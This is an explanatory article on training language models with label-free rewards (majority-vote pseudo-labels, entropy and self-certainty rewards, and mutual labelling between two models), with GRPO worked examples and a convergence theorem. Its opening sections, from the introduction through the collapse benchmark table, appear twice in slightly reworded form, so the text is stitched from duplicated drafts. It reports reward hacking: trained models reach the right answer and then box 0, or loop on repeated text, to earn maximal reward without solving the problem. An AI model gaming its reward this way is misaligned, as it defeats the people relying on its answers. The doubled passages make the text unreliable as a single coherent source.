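# Rewarding language models for agreement across paraphrased questions, separate models and slowly updated teachers

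## Training a model on questions with no answer key

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to questions, a rule scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This has become a mainstream way to improve how models reason through mathematics and code, partly because the scoring rule in those fields can be simple. A program can compare the final answer with an answer key or run the code against tests.

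Answer keys are expensive to write, and for new or very hard questions there may be nobody who can write one. Several research groups have tried training on the questions alone, with a reward based on the model's own answers. The simplest version samples many answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. This works surprisingly well at first, but in many runs the model's answers later start to agree with each other without solving the problem. Newer methods try to keep the early gains by rewarding agreement with a different source, such as answers to a reworded version of the question or answers from a second model. Most of the experiments use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) and mathematics problems with short final answers.

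### Reward and advantage when the answer is known

The model in training is the *policy*. One sampled solution to a question, from the first line of working to the final answer, is a *rollout*. If the answer key gives $a$ for a question, the reward for a rollout $y$ is

$$r(a,y) = 1 \text{ if the final answer in } y \text{ matches } a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the *ground-truth reward*, the baseline for every method that works without an answer key. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training. The penalty is a small coefficient times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same text. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets the coefficient between 0.001 and 0.005, so the penalty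 is weak.

A reward of 1 means little in isolation, since on an easy question every rollout earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, deals with this by comparing rollouts on the same question with each other. The method comes from the DeepSeekMath paper, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and each rollout gets an *advantage*:

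$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The optimiser then makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so a correct line of algebra becomes less likely along with the wrong answer that follows it.

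Take eight rollouts of which three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. (These figures divide by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the formula. Code that divides by $G-1$ gives slightly smaller values.)

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator in this formula is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the rewards are nearly unanimous, the standard deviation is small and the odd one out gets a large advantage. For example, a single correct rollout among eight gets +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this among the biases of GRPO, though it's mostly harmless when the answer key is trustworthy.

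### The majority vote in place of the key

A *pseudo-label* is an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The most common way to get one is by *majority vote*, taking the most frequent final answer among several rollouts. Each rollout then gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't, and the rest of the training loop can stay the same.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), applied this to the questions of a test set, without the answers, and then scored the model on the same questions. They sampled 64 rollouts per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the GRPO update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9. But it fell from 29.1 to 27.7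 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The trained models became more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied their first labels. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels changing during training. Each step takes a new majority vote over the policy's current answers, so the labels become more accurate as the answers improve.

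Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, independently arrived at the same reward and trained with it for longer on ordinary training sets. They also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 rollouts per question. On two of their three training sets, majority voting matched the best held-out accuracy of training with ground-truth reward, within statistical error. On the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with the answer key. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the run with the key kept improving slowly. Accuracy fell in the same way when a model trained on the MATH problems for more than two passes through the data.

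*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites work that attributes some gains from label-free training to spurious rewards or to contamination, where test questions were already in the model's earlier training data. A rise from 12.9 to 40.2 is therefore weaker evidence of new ability than it looks, though it shows that the reward can bring out something the model wasn't using.

### Eight rollouts and a wrong vote

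The mechanics are easiest to see on one question, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. Let $m/n$ be the value, in lowest terms, of

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3}}}$$

The question asks for $m+n$, and the fraction $m/n$ is 109/33, so the correct answer is 142. Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts (the counts are invented). Three end in 142, four end in 109 because they stop at the numerator, and one ends in 33, so 109 wins the vote.

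| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward with the key | Advantage with the key | Reward with the vote | Advantage with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −1 |
| 109 | 4 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +1 |
| 33 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −1 |

With four rewards of 1 and four of 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is +1 or −1. The update makes all three correct solutions less likely and the four incomplete ones more likely. The next time this question comes up, 109 will probably win by a larger margin. If the split reaches seven to one, the last rollout that still ends in 142 gets −2.65, because GRPO's normalisation now amplifies the penalty on the rare correct answer. At eight to zero, every advantage is zero, so the vote provides no gradient away from 109, and only the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards its old behaviour.

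*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which a popular wrong answer gains vote share from round to round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under this reward, the probability of the policy's initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. How often the most likely answer is wrong depends on the questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out complex reasoning tasks, where the majority answer may reflect a systematic bias.

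Majority voting can help even on hard questions, partly because a wrong label can still give a wrong answer the reward it should get. In the last row of the table, the rollout that ended in 33 correctly got a negative advantage even though the label was wrong. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) credits the TTRL work with this observation, known as a "lucky hit". In the example, it makes only one of the eight rewards correct, because the wrong answers are concentrated on 109. Suppose instead that the policy finds the question much harder, so that two rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The label is still wrong, but six of the eight rewards are what the answer key would have given.

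*Label accuracy* is the share of questions on which the vote is right. *Reward accuracy* is the share of individual rewards that match what the answer key would have given, and it can be much higher. Pan and colleagues tracked both while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL. Reward accuracy fell from near 95 percent to about 80, while label accuracy stayed around 70. They argue that the reward pushes the policy towards more uniform answers, so when the vote is wrong, more of the wrong answers match it and are rewarded.

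That run stopped improving, but its accuracy didn't collapse. The TTRL model in the same study still scored 65.1 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, up from 53.5 for the base model. This is roughly what the proposition predicts. If training only makes the policy settle on the answer it was already most likely to give to each question, the questions where that answer was right stay right. The drop in the longer runs of Shafayat and colleagues needs a further explanation. They point out that the reward depends only on consistency, so a policy that gives the same answer to every question also earns the maximum. Training may well find that policy if it's easier to reach than one that solves the problems.

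### What collapse looks like

*Collapse* means that the reward stays high while accuracy falls, because the model has learned to get a high reward without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the continued-fraction question to models they had trained with several different rewards, and printed the full outputs.

The majority-vote model correctly simplifies the fraction from the inside out to 109/33, notes that $m=109$ and $n=33$, and adds them to get 142. Then it writes that the value of $m+n$ is 0. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a `\boxed{}` command so that the reward program can find it, and the model puts 0 there. If every rollout boxes 0, the vote is unanimous and every rollout earns a reward of 1.

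*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same behaviour with another training setup, in which Qwen2.5-3B had 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one rollout, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, but boxes 0 as its final answer. In another, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and boxes 0 again.

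In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the collapsed model produced a near-random string of tokens and then a fixed template answer that hardly depended on the question. Collapsed models gave a constant answer in all three studies, but they didn't always produce sound reasoning before it. Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation can't be the whole cause of collapse.

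Zhang and colleagues also tested two rewards that don't use voting. An *entropy* reward is higher when the model's predictions have low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on a few possible next tokens. A *self-certainty* reward is higher when predictions are far from uniform, which has a similar effect. Both rewards rely on confidence as a sign of correctness. The easiest way to be confident about the next token is to repeat earlier text, and both models learned to do this. On one problem, the entropy model correctly reaches 109/33, then repeats "Simplify the next fraction", adding one more layer each time until it hits the length limit. The self-certainty model never starts on the problem and instead writes paragraph after paragraph about needing to understand mathematics in order to understand mathematical problems.

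The two kinds of failure do very different amounts of damage outside mathematics, as Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after collapse, in percent. The "before" score comes from a model that had already trained with the reward in question but hadn't yet collapsed. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, CRUX tests reasoning about what short programs do, LiveCodeBench asks for working code, and MMLU-Pro covers 14 academic and professional subjects.

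| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | CRUX | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 → 2.8 | 64.1 → 4.9 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 26.2 → 24.4 | 51.1 → 50.2 |
| Entropy | 76.6 → 2.8 | 82.8 → 2.4 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 26.4 → 18.6 | 50.2 → 28.1 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 → 2.8 | 44.8 → 3.3 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 25.9 → 14.2 | 48.8 → 29.7 |

All three rewards wreck the mathematics scores. On AIME 2024, which I've left out of the table for width, each model ends at zero.

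## Training a model on questions with no answer key

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to questions, a rule scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It is now a mainstream way to improve how models reason through mathematics and code, partly because the scoring rule in those fields can be simple. A program can compare the final answer with an answer key, or run the code against tests.

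The expensive part of training a model on questions is writing the answer key, and for new or very hard questions there may be nobody who can write it. Several research groups have therefore tried training on the questions alone, with a reward computed from the model's own answers. The simplest version samples many answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. This works surprisingly well at first, but in many runs the model later starts giving consistent answers without solving the problem. Newer methods try to keep the early gains by rewarding agreement with answers from a different source, such as a paraphrase of the question or a second model. Most of the experiments use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) and mathematics problems with short final answers.

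### Reward and advantage when the answer is known

The model in training is the *policy*. One sampled solution to a question, from the first line of working to the final answer, is a *rollout*. If the answer key gives $a$ for a question, the reward for a rollout $y$ is

$$r(a,y) = 1 \text{ if the final answer in } y \text{ matches } a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the *ground-truth reward*, and it is the baseline for every method that works without an answer key. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training. The penalty is a small coefficient times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set the coefficient between 0.001 and 0.005 in *Co-rewarding*,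 so the penalty is weak.

A reward of 1 means little in isolation, since on an easy question every rollout earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, deals with this by comparing rollouts on the same question with each other. The method comes from the DeepSeekMath paper, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and each rollout gets an *advantage*:

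$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The optimiser then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so when a wrong answer is penalised, a correct line of algebra before it also becomes less likely.

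Take eight rollouts of which three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. (These figures divide by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the formula. Code that divides by $G-1$ gives slightly smaller values.)

In this formula, if all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the rewards are nearly unanimous, the standard deviation is small and the one rollout that differs gets a large advantage, so a single correct rollout among eight gets +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this among the biases of GRPO. This bias is a bigger problem when the labels are wrong.

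### The majority vote in place of the key

A *pseudo-label* is an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The most common way to get one is a *majority vote*, which takes the most frequent final answer among several rollouts. Each rollout then gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't, and the rest of the training loop can stay the same.

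In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to the questions of a test set, without the answers, and then scored the model on the same questions. They sampled 64 rollouts per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the GRPO update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, went from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9. However, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7.

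The trained models became more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote, even though that vote supplied the first labels. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels changing during training. The policy votes again at every step, and the vote improves as its answers improve.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, proposed the same reward at about the same time, but trained on ordinary training sets and tested on separate problems. They also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 rollouts per question. On two of their three training sets, training with the majority-vote reward matched the best accuracy of training with ground-truth reward, within statistical error. On the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with the answer key. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while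 the run with the answer key kept improving slowly. Accuracy fell in the same way when they trained on the MATH problems for more than two passes.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites work that traces some improvements in label-free training to spurious rewards or to contamination, meaning test questions that were already in the model's earlier training data. A rise from 12.9 to 40.2 is therefore weaker evidence of new ability than it looks, though it shows that the reward can bring out something the model wasn't using.

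### Eight rollouts and a wrong vote

The mechanics are easiest to see on one question, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. Let $m/n$ be the value, in lowest terms, of

$$3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3+\cfrac{1}{3}}}$$

The problem is to find $m+n$ for the fraction $m/n = 109/33$, so the correct answer is 142. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy writes eight rollouts. Three end in 142, four end in 109 because they stop at the numerator, and one ends in 33, so the vote selects 109.

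| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward with the key | Advantage with the key | Reward with the vote | Advantage with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −1 |
| 109 | 4 | 0 | −0.77 | 1 | +1 |
| 33 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −1 |

With four rewards of 1 and four of 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is exactly +1 or −1. The update makes all three correct solutions less likely and the four incomplete ones more likely, so 109 will probably win the vote by more the next time this question comes up. If the split reaches seven to one, the last rollout that still ends in 142 gets an advantage of −2.65, because GRPO's normalisation penalises the correct answer more heavily when it is rare. At eight to zero, all the advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty still pushes the policy back towards its old behaviour.

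*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which a popular wrong answer gains vote share from round to round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under this reward, the probability of the policy's already most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. How often the most likely answer is wrong depends on the questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out complex reasoning tasks, where the majority answer may reflect a systematic bias.

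Majority voting can still help on hard questions, partly because a wrong label still gives the correct reward to any wrong answer that doesn't match it. In the last row of the table, for example, the rollout that ended in 33 correctly got a negative advantage even though the label was wrong. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) credits Zuo and colleagues with this observation, which is called a "lucky hit". It makes only one of the eight rewards correct in the example, because the wrong answers cluster on 109. If the policy did so badly that two rollouts agreed on one wrong answer and the other six each gave a different wrong answer, the label would still be wrong, but six of the eight rewards would match those from an answer key.

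*Label accuracy* is the share of questions on which the vote is right. *Reward accuracy* is the share of individual rewards that match what the answer key would have given, and it can be much higher. Pan and colleagues tracked both while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL. Reward accuracy fell from about 95 percent to about 80, while label accuracy stayed around 70. They attribute the fall to the reward pushing the policy towards more uniform answers. More wrong answers then match a wrong label, which leaves fewer lucky hits, where a wrong label still produces the correct reward.

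Accuracy in that run stopped improving but didn't collapse. The TTRL model in the same study still scored 65.1 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, up from 53.5 for the base model. This fits the proposition, because if the policy only settles on the answer it already gave most often to each question, it keeps getting right the questions where that answer was correct. That doesn't explain the steep fall that Shafayat and colleagues saw. They point out that the reward depends only on consistency, so a policy that gives the same answer to *every* question also earns the maximum. Training may well produce that policy if it is easier to reach than one that solves the problems.

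### What collapse looks like

*Collapse* means that the reward stays high while accuracy falls, because the model has learned to earn the reward without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the continued-fraction question to models they had trained with several rewards, and printed the outputs.

The majority-vote model simplifies the fraction from the inside out to 109/33, identifies $m=109$ and $n=33$, and adds them to get the correct answer, 142. It then writes that the value of $m+n$ is 0 and puts 0 in the `\boxed{}` command, where the prompt requires the final answer and the reward program reads it. If every rollout boxes 0, the vote is unanimous and every rollout earns a reward of 1.

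*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a different training setup, with Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one rollout, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gives 0 as its boxed final answer. In another, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again boxes 0.

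Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model produced a near-random string of tokens and then a template answer that hardly depended on the question. The models in all these cases gave a constant answer, but only some produced sound reasoning before it. Shafayat and colleagues also used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation can't be the whole cause of collapse.

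Zhang and colleagues also tested two rewards that don't use voting. An *entropy* reward favors low-entropy predictions, which put most of the probability on a few possible next tokens. A *self-certainty* reward favors predictions that are far from uniform, which has a similar effect. Both treat confidence as a sign of correctness. An easy way to be confident about the next token is to repeat the previous ones, and both models learned to do this. The entropy model correctly reaches 109/33, then keeps writing "Simplify the next fraction", adding one more layer each time until it hits the length limit. The self-certainty model writes paragraph after paragraph about needing to understand mathematics in order to understand mathematical problems, without ever starting on the problem.

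These failures do very different amounts of damage outside mathematics. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-4B-Base before and after collapse. The "before" scores come from a model that had already trained with the reward but hadn't yet collapsed. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, CRUX tests reasoning about what short programs do, LiveCodeBench tests writing working code, and MMLU-Pro covers 14 subject areas.

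| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | CRUX | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 → 2.8 | 64.1 → 4.9 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 26.2 → 24.4 | 51.1 → 50.2 |
| Entropy | 76.6 → 2.8 | 82.8 → 2.4 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 26.4 → 18.6 | 50.2 → 28.1 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 → 2.8 | 44.8 → 3.3 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 25.9 → 14.2 | 48.8 → 29.7 |

All three rewards reduce the mathematics score to exactly 2.8, or 14 questions out of 500, and it is unclear why the scores are identical. Under majority voting, however, the CRUX score barely changes and stays well above the 38.9 that the model scored before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the collapse mostly affects the answer format. On this reading, the model has learned what to put in the answer box but its reasoning is largely intact, and the code and multi-subject benchmarks aren't scored from the box. Repetition, by contrast, affects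 how the model generates text in general, so it carries over to any task.

They offer this as a likely explanation but didn't isolate it in an experiment. Their sample outputs on CRUX fit it, since the majority-vote model reasons coherently to a correct solution while the other two loop. Other majority-vote collapses may still hurt performance on code. A model that emits near-random tokens before its answer, as in the runs of Shafayat and colleagues, would presumably do badly on every task.

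Without any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base scores 71.2 on MATH500. Training with majority voting as the reward raised this to 73.4, a gain of about two points. Training on the same questions with ground-truth reward raised it to 83.6, a gain of about twelve.

It's hard to predict how soon a given run will collapse. Zhang and colleagues used 8 rollouts per question and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and their majority-vote runs on this data collapsed within about 300 steps. Shafayat and colleagues used 32 rollouts and a third of that learning rate, and their runs lasted 400 steps or more. It's unclear whether the extra rollouts or the lower learning rate made the difference, because the studies also used different models, algorithms and numbers of questions per step (128 in one, 16 in the other).

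The onset was at least visible in the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, where the reward and the KL divergence both jumped just as test accuracy began to fall. Their remedy is to stop training early, using a small validation set with known answers to find the peak. This keeps the gains made so far, but it requires some answers and does nothing to extend the run. A theory that predicts the outcome in advance would be better, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* describes when label-free training works as unsettled, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the lack of a formal framework for when such labels are reliable.

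### A second source for the label

In every run so far, the pseudo-label came from the same rollouts it scored, so a policy that boxes 0 everywhere also moves the label to 0. The alternative is to take the label from a second *view*. A view is one source of answers to a problem, which can be a wording of the question, a model, a prompt or a solution format. An *agreement reward* is 1 when a rollout's answer matches the pseudo-label from another view, and 0 otherwise. *Decoupling* means building the pseudo-label from something other than the rollouts it scores. Its purpose is to make it harder for the policy to raise its reward just by changing its own answers.

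The second label can come from four places:

- A paraphrase: the policy also answers a reworded version of the question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other, which is only a partial decoupling because the same weights produce both.
- A teacher copy: a second set of weights follows the policy slowly, as a moving average of its past versions, and votes on the label in its place.
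- A peer model: another model with its own weights answers the same question and supplies the label.
- A program: the system runs code for the problem and uses the result as the label or as a check on the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose, as in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

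## Why a label from outside the current answers resists collapse

In the continued-fraction example, the policy's own eight rollouts chose the label, and 109 beat the correct answer, 142. Suppose instead that the label comes from another view, such as a second model, and stays the same whatever these eight rollouts contain. The advantages then depend on which answer the other view supplies:

| Outside label | Three rollouts ending in 142 | Four ending in 109 | One ending in 33 |
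|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 109 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 33 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Any other answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an outside label of 142, the advantages are the same as with an answer key, even though 142 was in the minority. The benefit is largest when the correct answer is rare. If seven rollouts end in 109 and one in 142, the policy's own vote gives the correct rollout an advantage of −2.65, while an outside label of 142 gives it +2.65.

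An outside label can also be wrong, and then it does as much damage as a wrong vote. A label of 33 even strongly reinforces an answer the policy rarely produced. If no rollout matches the label, as when all eight answer 109 and the label is 142, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. This protects the policy from strange labels, but it also means that an outside label can't correct a policy that has stopped producing the correct answer.

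In a single step, an outside label is better only if it is more often right. Over many steps, it can also break the loop in which training on a wrong vote makes that vote more likely to win again. The simplest way to do this is to compute the labels once and never update them. Shafayat and colleagues did this with majority votes taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Training on the stored labels was much more stable than taking a new vote at every step, and performance was comparable. A better labeller can't explain the stability, because the labels came from the same model that then trained on them. The result is also in tension with Zuo and colleagues' view that label-free training works because the labels improve along the way.

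### How a model's own vote decides its direction

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, work out where these updates lead, first for a model that votes on its own labels and then for two models that supply each other's labels. They consider one question and treat all wrong answers as a single alternative. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout is correct, and let $C$ be the number of correct rollouts in a group of $G$.

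If the label is correct, the $C$ correct rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. If the label is wrong, the rewards swap. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{C(G-C)}/G$ in both cases, so a wrong label flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size.

The next step is to find how an update changes $p$. It's easiest to use the log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise and fall with $p$. The gradient with respect to $\ell$ is

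$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(X_i - p),$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the term with $p$ drops out. What remains is the total advantage of the correct rollouts divided by $G$, which simplifies to

$$g = \pm\frac{\sqrt{C(G-C)}}{G},$$

with a plus sign for a correct label and a minus sign for a wrong one. With three of eight rollouts correct, the size is $\sqrt{15}/8$, or about 0.48.

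Under self-reward, where the label is the majority vote of the same rollouts, the sign depends on $C$. The label is correct if more than half of the rollouts are. (Yang and colleagues take $G$ to be odd, which rules out ties.) To find the average update, pair each outcome that has $c$ correct rollouts, where $c > G/2$, with the outcome that has $G-c$. The two updates have the same size and opposite signs, so only their probabilities matter:

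$$\frac{\Pr(C=c)}{\Pr(C=G-c)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2c-G}$$

Because the exponent is positive, the upward update in every pair is more likely than the downward one when $p$ is above 1/2, and less likely when $p$ is below 1/2. With three rollouts, for example, the average update to the log-odds is proportional to $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is about +0.07 at $p=0.6$ and −0.07 at $p=0.4$.

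Self-reward therefore sends $p$ to 1 if it starts above 1/2 and to 0 if it starts below. For example, accuracy of 60 percent on a question rises to 100 percent, and accuracy of 40 percent falls to zero. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows the downward case on a whole benchmark. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on AIME 2025, where its votes were almost always wrong, the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose towards 100 percent while accuracy fell to zero.

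### Two models that label each other

Now take two models, A and B, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of answering the question correctly. B's majority vote is the label for A's rollouts, and A's vote is the label for B's. The size of A's update still depends on A's rollouts, but its sign now depends on B's. The two groups of rollouts are independent, so the average update to A's log-odds is a product:

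$$\big(2V(p_B)-1\big)\times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sqrt{C_A(G-C_A)}}{G}\right]$$

Here $V(p_B)$ is the probability that B's majority vote is correct. The first factor is positive when $p_B$ is above 1/2 and negative when it is below, and the second factor is always positive. Whether A improves therefore depends only on B, and A's own answers affect only how fast A changes.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives an independent check on the first factor. It analyses GRPO with a grader that makes random mistakes, and finds that the model learns in the right direction if the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1. Learning reverses if they add up to more than 1. If there are only two answers and a label is correct with probability $V$, both error rates are $1-V$, so one minus their sum is $2V-1$.

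If both models start above 1/2, both improve, and if both start below, both get worse. The interesting case is when they disagree, say with $p_A$ below 1/2 and $p_B$ above it. B's labels then pull A up while A's labels pull B down, and the first to cross 1/2 joins the other on its side. Yang and colleagues prove that the model that starts closer to 1/2 crosses first. This gives their main theorem:

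- If $p_A + p_B > 1$, both models end up always correct.
- If $p_A + p_B < 1$, both end up always wrong.
- If the sum is exactly 1, both move to 1/2 and stay there.

The proof uses a quantity $F(p)$ that measures distance from 1/2. It is zero at 1/2, increases towards both 0 and 1, and has the same value at $p$ and $1-p$. Yang and colleagues choose it so that $F(p_A)$ and $F(p_B)$ always change at the same rate, which keeps the difference between them constant. If B starts further from 1/2 than A, $F(p_B)$ stays larger than $F(p_A)$, so $F(p_A)$ must reach zero first.

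Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two models that have complementary strengths. On half of the questions, A is correct with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. On the other half, these probabilities are swapped, so each model starts with an average accuracy of 0.55. Under self-reward, each model's accuracy rises to 1 on the half where it starts above 1/2 and falls to 0 on the other half, which lowers its average to 0.5. When the models label each other, their starting probabilities sum to 1.1 on every question, and both reach an accuracy of 1. With three rollouts per model, the equations show the stronger model falling only slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.86, by the time the weaker one reaches 0.5, after which both rise.

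The same theorem also implies that mutual labelling can do harm. Suppose the two models' probabilities of giving the right answer are 0.6 and 0.1. Under self-reward, the first model's probability goes to 1 and the second's to 0. If they label each other, both end up wrong, because the probabilities sum to 0.7, which is below 1. With three rollouts each, the first model's majority vote is right only 65 percent of the time, while the second model's is wrong 97 percent of the time. The second model also learns slowly, because only 27 percent of its groups contain both a right and a wrong answer. By the time the first model has dropped to 0.5, the second has risen from 0.1 to only about 0.102. If half of the questions had these probabilities and the other half had them swapped between the models, each model would end with an accuracy of 0.5 under self-reward and zero under mutual labelling.

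Yang and colleagues present the theorem as showing that mutual labelling enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up correct. It also enlarges the set from which both end up wrong. In a square with $p_A$ on one axis and $p_B$ on the other, each region grows from a quarter of the area to half, and the mixed outcome, where one model is right and the other wrong, disappears. Averaged over the square, final accuracy is one half under either scheme. Mutual labelling therefore helps only if, when real pairs of models disagree, the right model's $p$ tends to be further from 1/2 than the wrong model's.

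Two identical models therefore gain nothing in this analysis. If $p_A = p_B$ on every question, their sum is above 1 exactly when each is above 1/2, so the outcome is the same as under self-reward. Separate weights aren't enough if the models find the same questions hard. The older theory of co-training, in which two learners label examples for each other, similarly requires that their errors differ.

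### Where the two-answer model is too simple

The theorem describes the average update in very small steps, without GRPO's clipping rule or the KL penalty. A KL penalty would pull each model back towards its starting behaviour, so a real policy's probabilities might not reach 0 or 1. The analysis also treats each question separately, but in a real model an update on one question changes the answers to others. The requirement of an odd number of rollouts matters less, because a vote over 12 rollouts with ties broken at random is exactly as accurate as a vote over 11.

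Equal learning rates matter more. If the rates differ, the faster learner also loses its correct answers faster while the other's labels are wrong. In the example with 0.9 and 0.2, again with three rollouts, both models end up wrong instead of right if the stronger one learns about 2.9 times as fast as the weaker one, even though their starting probabilities still sum to 1.1. Two models from different families can respond differently to the same nominal learning rate, so the sum is only a rough guide in practice.

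The two-answer model's biggest simplification is that it allows only one wrong answer. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10 percent of the time. The two-answer model puts $p$ at 0.3 and predicts that self-reward will drive it to zero. But the correct answer is three times as common as any rival, so it will usually win the vote. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses majority voting with any number of answers and shows that if each answer has its own independently adjustable score, the most likely answer gains on every other answer on average. The threshold for the correct answer is therefore the share of its strongest rival, which can be far below 1/2. This agrees with the proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that the initially most likely answer takes over.

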